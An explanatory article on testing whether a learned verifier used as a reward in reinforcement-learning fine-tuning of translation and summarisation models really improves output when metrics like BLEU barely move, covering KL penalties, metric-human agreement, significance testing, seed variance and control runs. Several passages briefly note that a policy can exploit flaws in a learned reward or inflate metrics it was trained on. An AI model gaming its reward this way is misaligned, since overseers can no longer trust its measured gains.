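# Judging whether a learned verifier improves reinforcement-learning fine-tuning when automatic metrics barely change

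## Learned rewards, fine-tuning and the scores used to evaluate text

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a text generator such as a translation system, a summariser or a chatbot. The generator writes outputs, each output gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scorer is often a trained model, which developers use when they can't write a program to measure what they want, such as whether a paragraph reads well. To find out whether fine-tuning helped, they usually compare the generator before and after on an automatic metric, which needs no human raters, and the difference is often a fraction of a point.

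In an invented example, a team has a translation system that scores 34.0 on BLEU, a metric that counts word sequences shared with a human translation. The team trains a second model, a verifier, to estimate on a scale from 0 to 1 how likely a translation is to be acceptable, and fine-tunes the system against it. BLEU rises to 34.4, and the verifier's mean score for the system's translations rises from 0.61 to 0.74. The verifier costs money to train and run, so the team has to decide whether it improved the translations enough to justify the expense. The verifier's score is weak evidence of improvement because the fine-tuning directly raised it. BLEU wasn't used in the training, but it barely changed, and it measures only part of what makes a translation good.

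### The training loop

The base model is the model just before reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, whatever training it had earlier. The policy is the copy of the base model that the algorithm updates. A learned reward is any trained model whose score serves as the reward.

The loop for language models goes back to Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, who applied it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Each round has three steps:

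1. Sample: take a prompt *x* (here, a source sentence) and draw one or more outputs *y* from the policy.
2. Score: run the learned reward on each output to get a number *r(x, y)*.
3. Update: change the policy's weights so that outputs with better scores become more probable and outputs with worse scores less so.

One common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), judges each output against others for the same prompt. For example, if four translations of one sentence score 0.55, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.71, their mean is 0.62. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about −1.2, −0.3, 0 and +1.6. The update then pushes each translation's probability up or down in proportion to these values. If all four had scored 0.62, the policy would have learned nothing from that sentence.

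The quantity that training tries to maximise is usually

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{base})$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts and the policy's outputs. The second is a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the base model's. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the base model's. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in practice the reward is usually given once, at the end of the output, while the penalty is applied at every token (a word or piece of a word).

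The coefficient β sets the exchange rate between the two terms. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derived the policy that would maximise the objective exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal policy is the base model with its probabilities tilted towards high reward. Suppose the base model finds two translations equally likely, and the verifier scores them 0.61 and 0.74. With β = 1 the ideal policy prefers the second by a factor of 1.14. With β = 0.1 the factor is 3.7, and with β = 0.02 it is about 665.

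As β approaches zero, all the probability collects on the outputs with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward, and that in experiments it shows up as less fluent and less varied text. The penalty also keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. So some of a fine-tuned model's fluency is preserved from the base model.

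Some researchers omit the penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four recent works with good results at β = 0, and Sagtani and Garg's *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also omits it in an experiment closely relevant to the translation team's problem.

### What supplies the reward

A reward model predicts which outputs people prefer. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four continuations of a text and asked for the best one. They then fitted *r* so that the chosen continuation *b* would have a high value of

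$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

Adding a constant to all four scores leaves this fraction unchanged, so only differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful. A reward model's average score has no natural zero.

A learned verifier is trained on a narrower question, which is whether an output meets a given criterion, such as being correct or coherent. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) drew 100 solutions per problem from a generator, labelled each by whether it reached the right final answer, and trained a verifier to output the probability that a solution is correct. Some solutions reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so these labels contain errors. Terms are used loosely in the literature, and *V-STaR* (2024) calls the same verifier an "outcome-supervised reward model", so it is safer to go by what a model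 was trained to predict than by its name.

Discriminators are an older kind of learned reward. A discriminator learns to tell machine-written text from human-written text, and the generator earns reward when the discriminator classifies its text as human-written. *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2023) traces this use to SeqGAN, a 2017 system. The method needs human-written text but no ratings, though text can resemble human writing without being good.

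A programmatic check involves no learned reward. A program tests whether the answer matches or the code runs, which takes very little compute and gives the same score every time. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends making tasks checkable in this way wherever possible, because a policy can more easily exploit flaws in a learned approximation. This advice is of limited use for translation, since a program can confirm that the numerals were preserved but not that the sentence is natural German. Even in mathematics, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong model-based verifier matters most where answers are hard to check by rule.

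The LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate outputs, falls between the two. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how such judges are usually used for open-ended tasks. A rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, the judge assesses each one, and a formula combines the results into a single reward.

### Training with a verifier or selecting with it

Any of these scorers can be used without training the generator. Cobbe and colleagues used their verifier only at test time, drawing 100 solutions to each problem and returning the one with the highest verifier score. This method, called best-of-*n* selection, leaves the generator's weights unchanged. The system must generate and score *n* outputs for every request. Training the generator takes more computation at the start, but the trained policy then generates only one output per request and doesn't need the verifier.

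The two uses are closely related. Korbak and colleagues describe filtering a model's samples as another way to approximate a tilted distribution like the one above, by sampling instead of changing weights. Selection is therefore the natural alternative to compare with any training run. The translation team already has the verifier and the base model, and could try best-of-*n* in an afternoon.

### What the automatic metrics measure

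BLEU compares a system's output with one or more human translations, known as references. For each length *n* from one to four words, it computes *p_n*, the share of the output's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference. It caps the credit for repeats, so an output of "the the the the" earns no more matches than the reference has instances of "the". It then combines the four shares:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\ln p_n\Big)$$

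The brevity penalty, BP, is below 1 when the whole output is shorter than the reference and 1 otherwise. The BLEU score is conventionally multiplied by 100. If the base model's translations were one per cent too short, correcting their length with every *p_n* unchanged would raise the score from 34.0 to about 34.3.

ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, also counts overlapping word sequences but emphasizes recall, which is how much of the reference appears in the output. Neither metric gives credit for a good paraphrase. Embedding-based metrics reduce this problem. BERTScore turns each token into a vector that reflects its meaning in context, matches each output token with the most similar one in the reference, and averages the similarities.

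Trained metrics learn from human ratings of translations. COMET is the best known. A current one is MetricX-25, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues built it by fine-tuning the open language model Gemma 3 on public data from WMT, the annual machine-translation evaluation campaign.

BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and standard COMET all need a reference text. CometKiwi, a relative of COMET, needs only the source and the translation. References are still useful, though. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025), large language models did well at ranking whole systems, but baseline metrics with references did better on individual segments.

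The choice of metric can change which system appears better. In *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a translation system by reinforcement learning on a reward that combined COMET with an LLM-based evaluator. On Chinese-to-English idioms, the system scored slightly below the best competing method on BLEU (24.62 to 24.95) but led on a separate score for idiom quality (0.728 to 0.643). Either BLEU gave too little credit to good paraphrases, or the system learned to produce translations that score well with model-based evaluators like those used in its training. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

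### Reward models and metrics as the same object

Li and colleagues' use of COMET as a reward is not unusual. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that learned rewards and trained metrics are the same kind of model, one that scores the quality of generated text. Rewards are used in training and metrics in reporting results, but separate research communities study them. Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and examined their citations. Citations between the fields made up under 10% of the total, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other reward-model work.

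Two small experiments suggest that the separation has led researchers to overlook useful trained metrics. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old model with only 550 million parameters, on the hard part of a reward-model benchmark, where the task is to pick the translation that people rated higher. For English-to-Chinese, it was correct 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It did much worse than GPT-4o on translations into English, scoring 59% against 71% from German and 59% against 77% from Chinese, so it looks more like a neglected baseline than a superior one. The other experiment tested how well metrics judge whether a summary's content is attributable to its source article. A metric trained for this task correlated with human judgments at 0.59, while no prompted language model exceeded 0.50.

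Because a learned verifier resembles a trained metric, the translation team can test it the same way, by comparing its scores with human ratings on translations it has never seen. But a trained metric may share the verifier's errors, especially if both learned from similar data, so a rise in both scores is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. Gehrmann wants the fields to share methods but stay separate, because a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target.

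### Fluency and coherence

Such a verifier is most often meant to improve fluency and coherence. Fluency is how grammatical and natural each sentence is. Coherence is how well the sentences fit together and fit the prompt or source. A text can have one without the other. For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) asked three experts to rate news summaries from 1 to 5. One summary, about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, got 4.7 for fluency but 2.7 for coherence, because each sentence read well but the pronouns were ambiguous and the order was muddled. Another, which contained the words "caught on camera camera camera", got 1.7 for fluency.

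Researchers do not use terms such as "fluency" uniformly. Some rating instructions equate fluency with grammatical correctness, while others, collected in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021), ask how the phrasing compares with a native speaker's or how likely it is that a human wrote the response. Two studies that report "improved fluency" may therefore have measured different things. Fabbri and colleagues rated factual agreement with the source separately from coherence.

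Their ratings suggest that a verifier has more room to improve coherence than fluency. Three strong pretrained summarisers of the time, T5, BART and Pegasus, averaged between 4.88 and 4.93 for fluency, almost the maximum, but only 4.00 to 4.18 for coherence. Most of the metrics tracked coherence less well than the other qualities the experts rated. Across systems, BLEU's rank correlation with the experts was 0.12 for coherence and 0.33 for fluency. This was partly because the human-written references in this dataset scored just 3.26 for coherence, so a summariser that became more coherent could move away from them and score lower.

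### Three claims inside "it helped"

When someone says that a learned verifier had real value, they are making three separate claims:

- The policy's text is better than the base model's.
- The learned reward caused the improvement.
- Cheaper means would not have done as well.

Each can be false even if the ones before it are true. The translation team's policy might write better German only because it trained longer on the right kind of sentence, with no contribution from the verifier's scores. Or the scores might have caused the improvement, but best-of-*n* selection with the same verifier, or a few thousand more human translations, might have achieved as much with fewer resources.

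Sagtani and Garg's experiment shows how easily a favourable comparison can lead readers to confuse these claims. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to diagnose faults in AI training jobs, and a program graded its answers. The original model averaged 0.309 out of 1 on the hard test set. Supervised fine-tuning on 1,200 worked answers raised the average to 0.828, and 60 steps of reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.830. On the tasks chosen in advance for the comparison, the reinforcement-learning stage added 0.22 points out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to +0.51. On a second set with altered surface forms, it added 0.33 points, and the lower end of the interval was just above zero.

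The full pipeline gained 51.8 points over the original model on that second set, but training on the worked answers accounts for 51.5 of them. The right baseline for testing a stage is the model that entered it, so the gain from reinforcement learning should be measured against the supervised model.

The gain was small even though 17 points remained available on the hard set. Sagtani and Garg suspect that the kind of error left limited it. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the supervised model had not mastered, its three sampled answers earned identical scores, and GRPO learns only from score differences within a group. They tested one small model with one training seed, and their worked answers were perfect by construction, which favours supervised training. Their grader was a program that recomputes the right answer, whereas the translation team's verifier is a learned approximation, so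 some of the rise in its score from 0.61 to 0.74 may come from its mistakes.

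## What a small change in an automatic metric can and cannot show

The translation team's BLEU score rose from 34.0 to 34.4 during fine-tuning. Several quite different histories could produce those numbers:

- The policy learned almost nothing, and the 0.4 points are chance.
- The translations improved in a way that BLEU does not measure.
- The translations changed but did not get better.
- Some translations got better, others got worse, and the changes nearly cancelled.

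The BLEU average can't separate these explanations, but they make different predictions about the outputs.

| Explanation | Policy's outputs beside the base model's | Metric differences, sentence by sentence | Blind human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no learning | Nearly identical | Mostly close to zero | Mostly ties |
| Unmeasured improvement | Clearly different | Scattered, with no pattern | Raters prefer the policy |
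| Change without improvement | Clearly different | Scattered, with no pattern | No preference, or raters prefer the base model |
| Cancelling gains and losses | Clearly different | Gains on one kind of text, losses on another | Preference depends on the kind of text |

The verifier's mean score rose from 0.61 to 0.74, so it is unlikely that the policy learned almost nothing, but the rise is consistent with any of the other explanations. BLEU looks the same whether the outputs improved in ways it doesn't measure or changed without improving, so the team needs human raters, or a metric that responds to the quality in question, to tell which happened.

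A model can improve in ways that an automatic metric doesn't measure. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models from three companies to reason in Greek. On a 1,000-question Greek test, the best of 15 fine-tuned versions scored 76.5, against 77.2 for the base model. But the base models wrote none of 1,000 reasoning traces in Greek, while the released fine-tuned models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. They were also judged more grammatical. Neither change could directly raise an accuracy score, which is based only on right answers.

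An average can hide opposite changes. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) tests whether AI agents can improve a language model in several fields at once. After one agent trained a small model, the model's mean score over five fields fell from 45.2 to 44.5, while its mathematics score fell by 6.7 points and its coding score rose by 5.5. These figures are means of three training runs, and the mathematics scores varied a lot between runs, so the size of the mathematics drop is uncertain.

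### How often raters agree with a small gain

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, measured how often human raters agree with a metric delta of a given size. They used ToShip23, a private collection of human ratings covering 6,530 pairs of translation systems in 94 languages. Their measure was pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the metric and the raters favour the same system:

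$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs where } \operatorname{sign}(\Delta_{\text{metric}}) = \operatorname{sign}(\Delta_{\text{human}})}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Over the whole collection, BLEU had a pairwise accuracy of 70.3%, and CometKiwi-22, a reference-free metric related to COMET, had 81.5%. Those figures mix easy pairs, where one system is far better, with hard ones. Kocmi and colleagues therefore grouped the pairs by metric delta, computing accuracy at each delta from the 300 pairs closest to it. For a delta of 1 BLEU point, those pairs have deltas from about 0.9 to 1.1. Large deltas are rarer, so for 3 points the range is wider, from 2.75 to 3.25.

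The resulting line was jagged, so they fitted a smooth curve to it:

$$f(x) = \frac{\varphi_1}{1 + e^{-\varphi_2 x}}$$

Here *x* is the delta, *φ₁* is the accuracy that the metric approaches when deltas are very large, and *φ₂* sets how quickly it approaches that accuracy. Inverting the curve gives the delta needed for a chosen level of agreement with raters, and the table below lists a selection of these deltas. ChrF counts shared character sequences, and BLEURT-20 is a trained metric with a different architecture from COMET. The COMET-family scores are on a scale of roughly 0 to 100.

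| Metric | 55% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.52 | 1.39 | 2.34 | never |
| ChrF | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 1.07 | 1.73 |
| COMET-22 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Raters would agree that a half-point gain is an improvement more than three-quarters of the time on COMET-22, but barely more than half the time on BLEU.

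The curve gives 50% at a difference of 0.27 BLEU points and 55% at 0.52, so interpolating gives about 53% for the translation team's 0.4 points. If the team knew only the BLEU difference, it should consider the fine-tuned system only slightly more likely than not to be better.

The second digit of that 53% means little. At a delta of zero the formula gives *φ₁*/2, and BLEU's *φ₁* is at most 0.9, so the fitted curve starts at 45% or lower and reaches 50%, the level of a coin toss, only at a delta of 0.27. Kocmi and colleagues call their choice of curve arbitrary. The fit also departs from the data at the upper end, where the unsmoothed line reaches 80% at about 3.5 BLEU points and the fitted curve reaches it at 2.34.

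### A model compared with its own base

The pooled figure may be too pessimistic for the translation team. Some pairs in ToShip23 are a baseline and an improved version from the same developers, and others are unrelated systems. At a difference of 2 BLEU points, the pooled accuracy is 77%, but it is about 90% for the related pairs and about 55% for the unrelated ones. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that nobody should use BLEU or ChrF to compare unrelated systems.

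A likely reason is that related systems phrase things alike. If BLEU scores a certain phrasing too low and both systems use it, both scores drop by the same amount and the difference between them doesn't change. A policy and its base model usually phrase most things the same way, so they should behave like a related pair. But reinforcement learning against a learned reward can push the policy into a new style, such as longer or more literal sentences, and then BLEU's errors no longer cancel. Kocmi and colleagues don't report what share of their related pairs came from such training, or give a separate figure for a delta as small as 0.4. The team can reasonably suppose that its odds are somewhat better than 53%, but it doesn't know by how much.

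Other features of the data support the opposite conclusion. BLEU's accuracy over all pairs fell from 73.9% for evaluations from 2019 to 2021 to 61.3% for those from 2022 and 2023. Newer systems may be closer in quality, and the later test material covered more domains. Almost none of the systems used large language models. Kocmi and colleagues also tried their thresholds on 1,414 pairs from the WMT campaigns. The general trend held, but raters agreed with COMET-22 more often than predicted and with an older reference-free version of COMET much less often.

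The thresholds also come entirely from translation, so a summarisation team can't use them. They apply only to systems that weren't trained to score well on the metric. Kocmi and colleagues warn against evaluating a system with a metric that was also used to build it, because the scores may be inflated. A team that uses COMET as its reward therefore can't use the table to interpret its COMET gain.

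### Why a significant difference can still be wrong

Researchers often defend a small delta by showing that it is statistically significant. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two systems really had equal average scores on the metric. It depends on the size of the test set as well as on the delta. For a metric that averages sentence scores, the usual test statistic is

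$$t = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{s}$$

where Δ is the delta, *n* is the number of test sentences and *s* is the standard deviation of the sentence-by-sentence differences. Take an invented COMET-22 gain of 0.1 with *s* = 4. On 500 sentences *t* is 0.56 and *p* is about 0.58. On 10,000 sentences *t* is 2.5 and *p* is about 0.01. The gain is now significant, but it is still a gain of 0.1, which agrees with raters about 55% of the time.

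Kocmi and colleagues saw this pattern with three pairs of real systems from WMT. They drew test sets of increasing size and computed the CometKiwi-22 delta and its *p*-value each time. The delta varied on sets of under 500 sentences and stayed about the same on larger ones, while the *p*-value kept falling. They still recommend significance tests, particularly for small deltas, because a delta that fails the test may be due only to chance in which sentences were sampled.

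A test of this kind can rule out bad luck in the choice of sentences, but not the possibility that the metric scores the wrong system higher. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) explains this in terms of bias and variance. It defines a system's true quality as the average of infinitely many human judgments. An estimate from a small sample of human ratings is then unbiased, because it is correct on average, but it has high variance, because it changes widely from sample to sample. A metric has low variance because it gives nearly the same answer on every test set, but it may be biased, meaning that its answer is consistently wrong.

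They resampled the data for 1,324 pairs of systems from WMT 2016 to 2019 and split each metric's errors into bias, variance and noise in the human rankings. BLEU disagreed with the human ranking on 14.1% of pairs. Bias accounted for 12.7 percentage points, variance for 0.7 and noise for 0.8. For ROUGE on summaries, the total was 29.6%, with bias accounting for 29.4 points. A larger test set reduces only the variance, so BLEU would have been wrong on more than a tenth of the pairs even with unlimited test data.

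Automatic metrics often reach significance where human ratings do not, because their scores are more consistent. Wei and Jia found that BERTScore reached significance on over half of the pairs of systems for which human ratings did not. Its consistency does not show whether it was right about those pairs.

Automatic metrics do have the advantage of low variance. Across the WMT data, BERTScore picked the better system as reliably as about 600 human ratings per system. When two systems are very close, a small human study can easily rank them in the wrong order, so a team shouldn't discard a significant metric gain because 50 ratings slightly favor the other system. These comparisons assume that crowdworkers are unbiased, as Wei and Jia acknowledge, and the systems compared are now at least seven years old.

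### Small gains between systems that are already good

The evidence from summarisation is older and more limited than Kocmi and colleagues' data, but it agrees with their findings. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) surveyed recent papers and found that the average reported gain on a standard set of news articles was 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words. They then asked how well ROUGE-1 ranks systems that are no more than 0.5 points apart.

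The study measured agreement between the metric and the raters with Kendall's τ. When there are no ties, τ is the number of pairs they order alike minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 is the value expected by chance. On the summaries in *SummEval*, τ was 0.45 over all pairs of systems and 0.08 over the close ones. On a second collection, REALSumm, it fell from 0.73 to 0.0. BERTScore's agreement with the raters dropped less, but its τ on *SummEval* still fell from 0.77 to 0.42 on the closest fifth of pairs.

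A τ of 0.08 corresponds to agreement on 54% of pairs, almost the same as the estimate for the translation team's BLEU gain. This figure is based on very little data. The analysis includes 16 systems from *SummEval*, which form 120 pairs. In about 24 of those pairs, the two systems scored within 0.5 points of each other, and 13 agreements and 11 disagreements would give the reported τ. The human rankings of such close systems were also unstable. Deutsch and colleagues say that definite conclusions may not be possible, but they expect that consistent gains over several years do reflect better systems, even if many individual gains do not.

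Automatic metrics also distinguish poorly between individual outputs that are all fairly good. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) reports crowdworkers' ratings, on a six-point scale, of 2,460 short descriptions of restaurants and hotels from three early neural and statistical generators. Word-based metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE correlated with informativeness ratings at 0.3 to 0.5 among outputs rated 1 or 2, but at no more than 0.2 among average and good outputs. Ratings of naturalness and overall quality followed the same pattern.

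One hotel description read "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello". Raters gave it a median score of 6, the top mark. The word-overlap metrics, rescaled to the same six-point scale, averaged 1.4 because the reference was much shorter and shared few words with the description.

Raters scored 64% of the outputs as good for naturalness, and at most 7% of outputs got low marks on any of the three qualities they rated. A modern base model produces even fewer bad sentences than those systems did. Most of the improvement a verifier could make is therefore from acceptable to good, where old word-matching metrics are weakest.

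### What modern metrics still miss

Trained metrics such as COMET usually track human judgment more closely than BLEU does, but *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) notes that they generalise poorly to language pairs and domains outside their training data. A team that translates legal contracts can't assume that COMET is as accurate on contracts as on news.

Coherence is harder still to measure. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether current metrics respond to it. They took translations of 23 English documents into Korean by nine systems and a human translator, and built mixed documents by combining segments from different translators. The segments stayed in order, but terms, forms of names and levels of politeness could shift from one to the next. Three raters saw 102 pairs of matching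 passages and were asked to pick the one by a single consistent translator. They chose the unmixed passage 87.3% of the time.

None of the 14 automatic metrics gave the mixed documents meaningfully lower scores, and every metric ranked the systems in the same order on both versions. Six of the metrics score each segment alone and then average, which almost guarantees this result. The failures of the other eight are more informative because these document-level metrics, which include an LLM judge, use text beyond the single segment. Several of them gave the mixed documents slightly higher scores.

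So if the translation team's verifier had made the German more consistent from sentence to sentence, we would expect a flat score on any of these metrics. Kim and colleagues tested only one language pair and one kind of incoherence. A policy that fixed wrong pronouns might still score somewhat higher, because a wrong pronoun can also be an error within its own sentence. Human ratings may not solve this either. Professional translators who scored segment by segment, with the whole document on screen, gave the two versions nearly equal marks.

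### How far scores move by chance

The team would get a delta other than 0.4 points if it trained again with a different random seed, the number that sets the order of the data and other chance elements of a run. The discussion so far has not accounted for this variation.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained one supervised configuration three times, changing only the random seed, but only after spending weeks building new training data to raise their Greek score. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured. It was also about twice the uncertainty from having only 1,000 test questions, which is the only kind of uncertainty most papers report.

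Reinforcement-learning runs vary by different amounts in different settings:

- In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), three runs with one reward differed by around ten percentage points at some settings. Runs with another reward differed by only a few points, and the broad ranking of the two rewards held.
- In *SD-Search* (2026), which trained question-answering models that use a search engine, five runs had standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points on large test sets and 2.2 to 2.8 points on a set of 125 questions.

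Most of the variation in results can come from sources other than the seed. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports an experiment that crossed three separate draws of training data with eight seeds. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and most of the rest came from the data draw and from unexplained differences between runs. A team that changes only the seed may therefore underestimate how much its result would vary.

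Scores can also move without any retraining, because many benchmarks sample the model's answers at random. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models 20 times each on mathematics tests. The standard deviation between runs of the same model was 5 to 15 points, and it was largest on a contest with 30 problems. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small. All the gains that recent papers had reported from reinforcement learning on 1.5-billion-parameter models were within the spread of the base model's own scores. Those models are now old, but one problem on a 30-problem test is still worth 3.3 points.

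How many training runs are enough depends on the spread and on the gain. *What Broke & Why* gives the standard approximation for comparing two training methods:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of runs per method, σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true gain. The *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. If σ is 5 points, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, detecting 3 points takes 44 and detecting 2 points takes about 99.

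The translation team needs fewer runs because it is comparing trained policies with one fixed base model. The base model's score doesn't vary between runs, so the factor of 2 disappears. If BLEU varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the team would need about five runs to detect a true gain of 0.4, or a few more because it would have to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs. If the team compared the verifier with a control reward, both scores would vary between runs and the factor of 2 would return.

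### A procedure for testing the delta

The team first needs to decide what it wants to know, because that determines whether it needs more training runs. It already has both the fine-tuned model and the base model, so it can decide whether to ship the first or keep the second without training again. It needs several more runs to claim that training against the verifier improves translation.

1. Choose the metrics before training. Use at least two from different families, such as BLEURT-20 and a COMET model, and leave out any metric that supplied the reward or closely resembles the verifier. A team that picks its metric afterwards will be tempted by whichever one rose.

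2. Train several times. Change the seed and, if possible, the sample of training data. Report every run. If training had no effect and BLEU varied by 0.3 between runs, the best of five runs would still show an average gain of about 0.35.

3. Score the base model and every policy with the same script, decoding settings and test sentences. In one case in *What Broke & Why*, a trained model beat its base by 16.7 points with one decoding mode and lost by 23.6 with another.

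4. For each policy, run a paired bootstrap over the test sentences. Draw a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, so that some sentences appear twice and others not at all. Compute both systems' scores on that set and record the difference. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) uses 10,000 such draws, takes the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval, and counts a difference as significant if the interval excludes zero.

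5. Break the delta down by sentence length, subject and difficulty, and read some of the outputs that changed most. Cancelling gains and losses will show up here if they follow any of those lines.

The pairing in step 4 matters because some sentences are hard for every system. If both systems' sentence scores have the same standard deviation and correlate at ρ, pairing multiplies the standard error of the difference by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for a policy and its base model, the standard error falls to about a third. But the bootstrap only simulates a new choice of test sentences, so it doesn't account for random variation between training runs or correct a metric's bias.

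Suppose the team trains five times and gets BLEU gains of 0.4, 0.1, 0.6, −0.1 and 0.5. The mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.29, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.66. The original run's gain was slightly above average, and the training may have had no effect on BLEU. If COMET-22 rose by about 0.5 in every run, the team would have better evidence, since raters usually prefer the higher-scoring system when the difference is that large. But the verifier and COMET might still share errors, and a larger test set would not show whether they do.

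## Control runs that show whether the learned reward caused the change

Suppose that raters preferred the translation team's policy to its base model in all of five training runs. The team still couldn't credit the verifier, because reinforcement-learning fine-tuning changes a model in several ways that have nothing to do with what the reward measures:

- The policy trains for longer on the task's own source sentences.
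- It learns from its own samples, which can make it more confident in words that it already favoured.
- It practises with the exact prompt format that the test uses.
- Its outputs get longer or shorter, and many metrics are sensitive to length.

Prompt format alone can account for a large gain. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 base models on mathematics problems with and without the official chat template, the markers that separate the user's question from the model's answer. The template lowered scores substantially, since the base models had not trained on it. When the researchers fine-tuned one of these models by reinforcement learning, much of its apparent gain only restored the score it already had without the template.

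Length can have a similar effect. Solway (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning*, trained a Llama 2 chat model to write one-sentence news summaries, once with supervised training and once with reinforcement learning. The learned reward came from a model trained to tell real summaries from corrupted ones, such as summaries with shuffled words or copies of the article. Solway also penalised every token beyond the reference's length. The reinforcement-learning model scored 0.39 on ROUGE-1 and the supervised model 0.26, but the supervised model's summaries averaged 42 words longer than the references. When Solway cut those summaries off at the first line break, their score rose to 0.40.

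A control run helps show whether a change came from the information in the learned reward or from something else in the training. The team repeats the training with the same data and settings but replaces the learned reward with a constant, a random number, or the verifier's real scores shuffled among the outputs. Any gain in this run has a cause other than the verifier's judgment of individual outputs.

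### A constant reward that matched BLEU

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, started with a German-to-English system that scored 30.31 BLEU on a news test set. They fine-tuned it with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm, using BLEU itself as the reward. The score rose to 30.73, and the gain was consistent across trials and starting models. They then repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, and the model reached 30.72. Several other reward functions gave scores from 30.73 to 30.84.

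To explain this, Choshen and colleagues looked at how REINFORCE treats the words that the model samples. For each sampled word *y*, it changes the parameters θ in proportion to

$$r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y)$$

which makes *y* more probable whenever the reward is positive. If the reward is constant, these changes average to zero over infinitely many samples, because the probabilities of all words always sum to one. Training, however, visits each context only a few times.

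Suppose the model gives two candidate words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The update raises the likely word's raw score by 0.2 units if the model samples that word, and lowers it by 0.8 units if the model samples the other. The average change is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, but a single update makes the likely word more probable in four cases out of five.

Choshen and colleagues call the result the peakiness effect, because probability collects on the words that the model already ranked highest. They measured it with entropy, which falls as a model concentrates its probability on fewer words. In a simulation with 10,000 word distributions taken from a translation system, one constant-reward update lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. In the full experiment with the BLEU reward, entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82. More of the reference words ranked first and fewer ranked second after training,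 and the constant reward produced a similar pattern.

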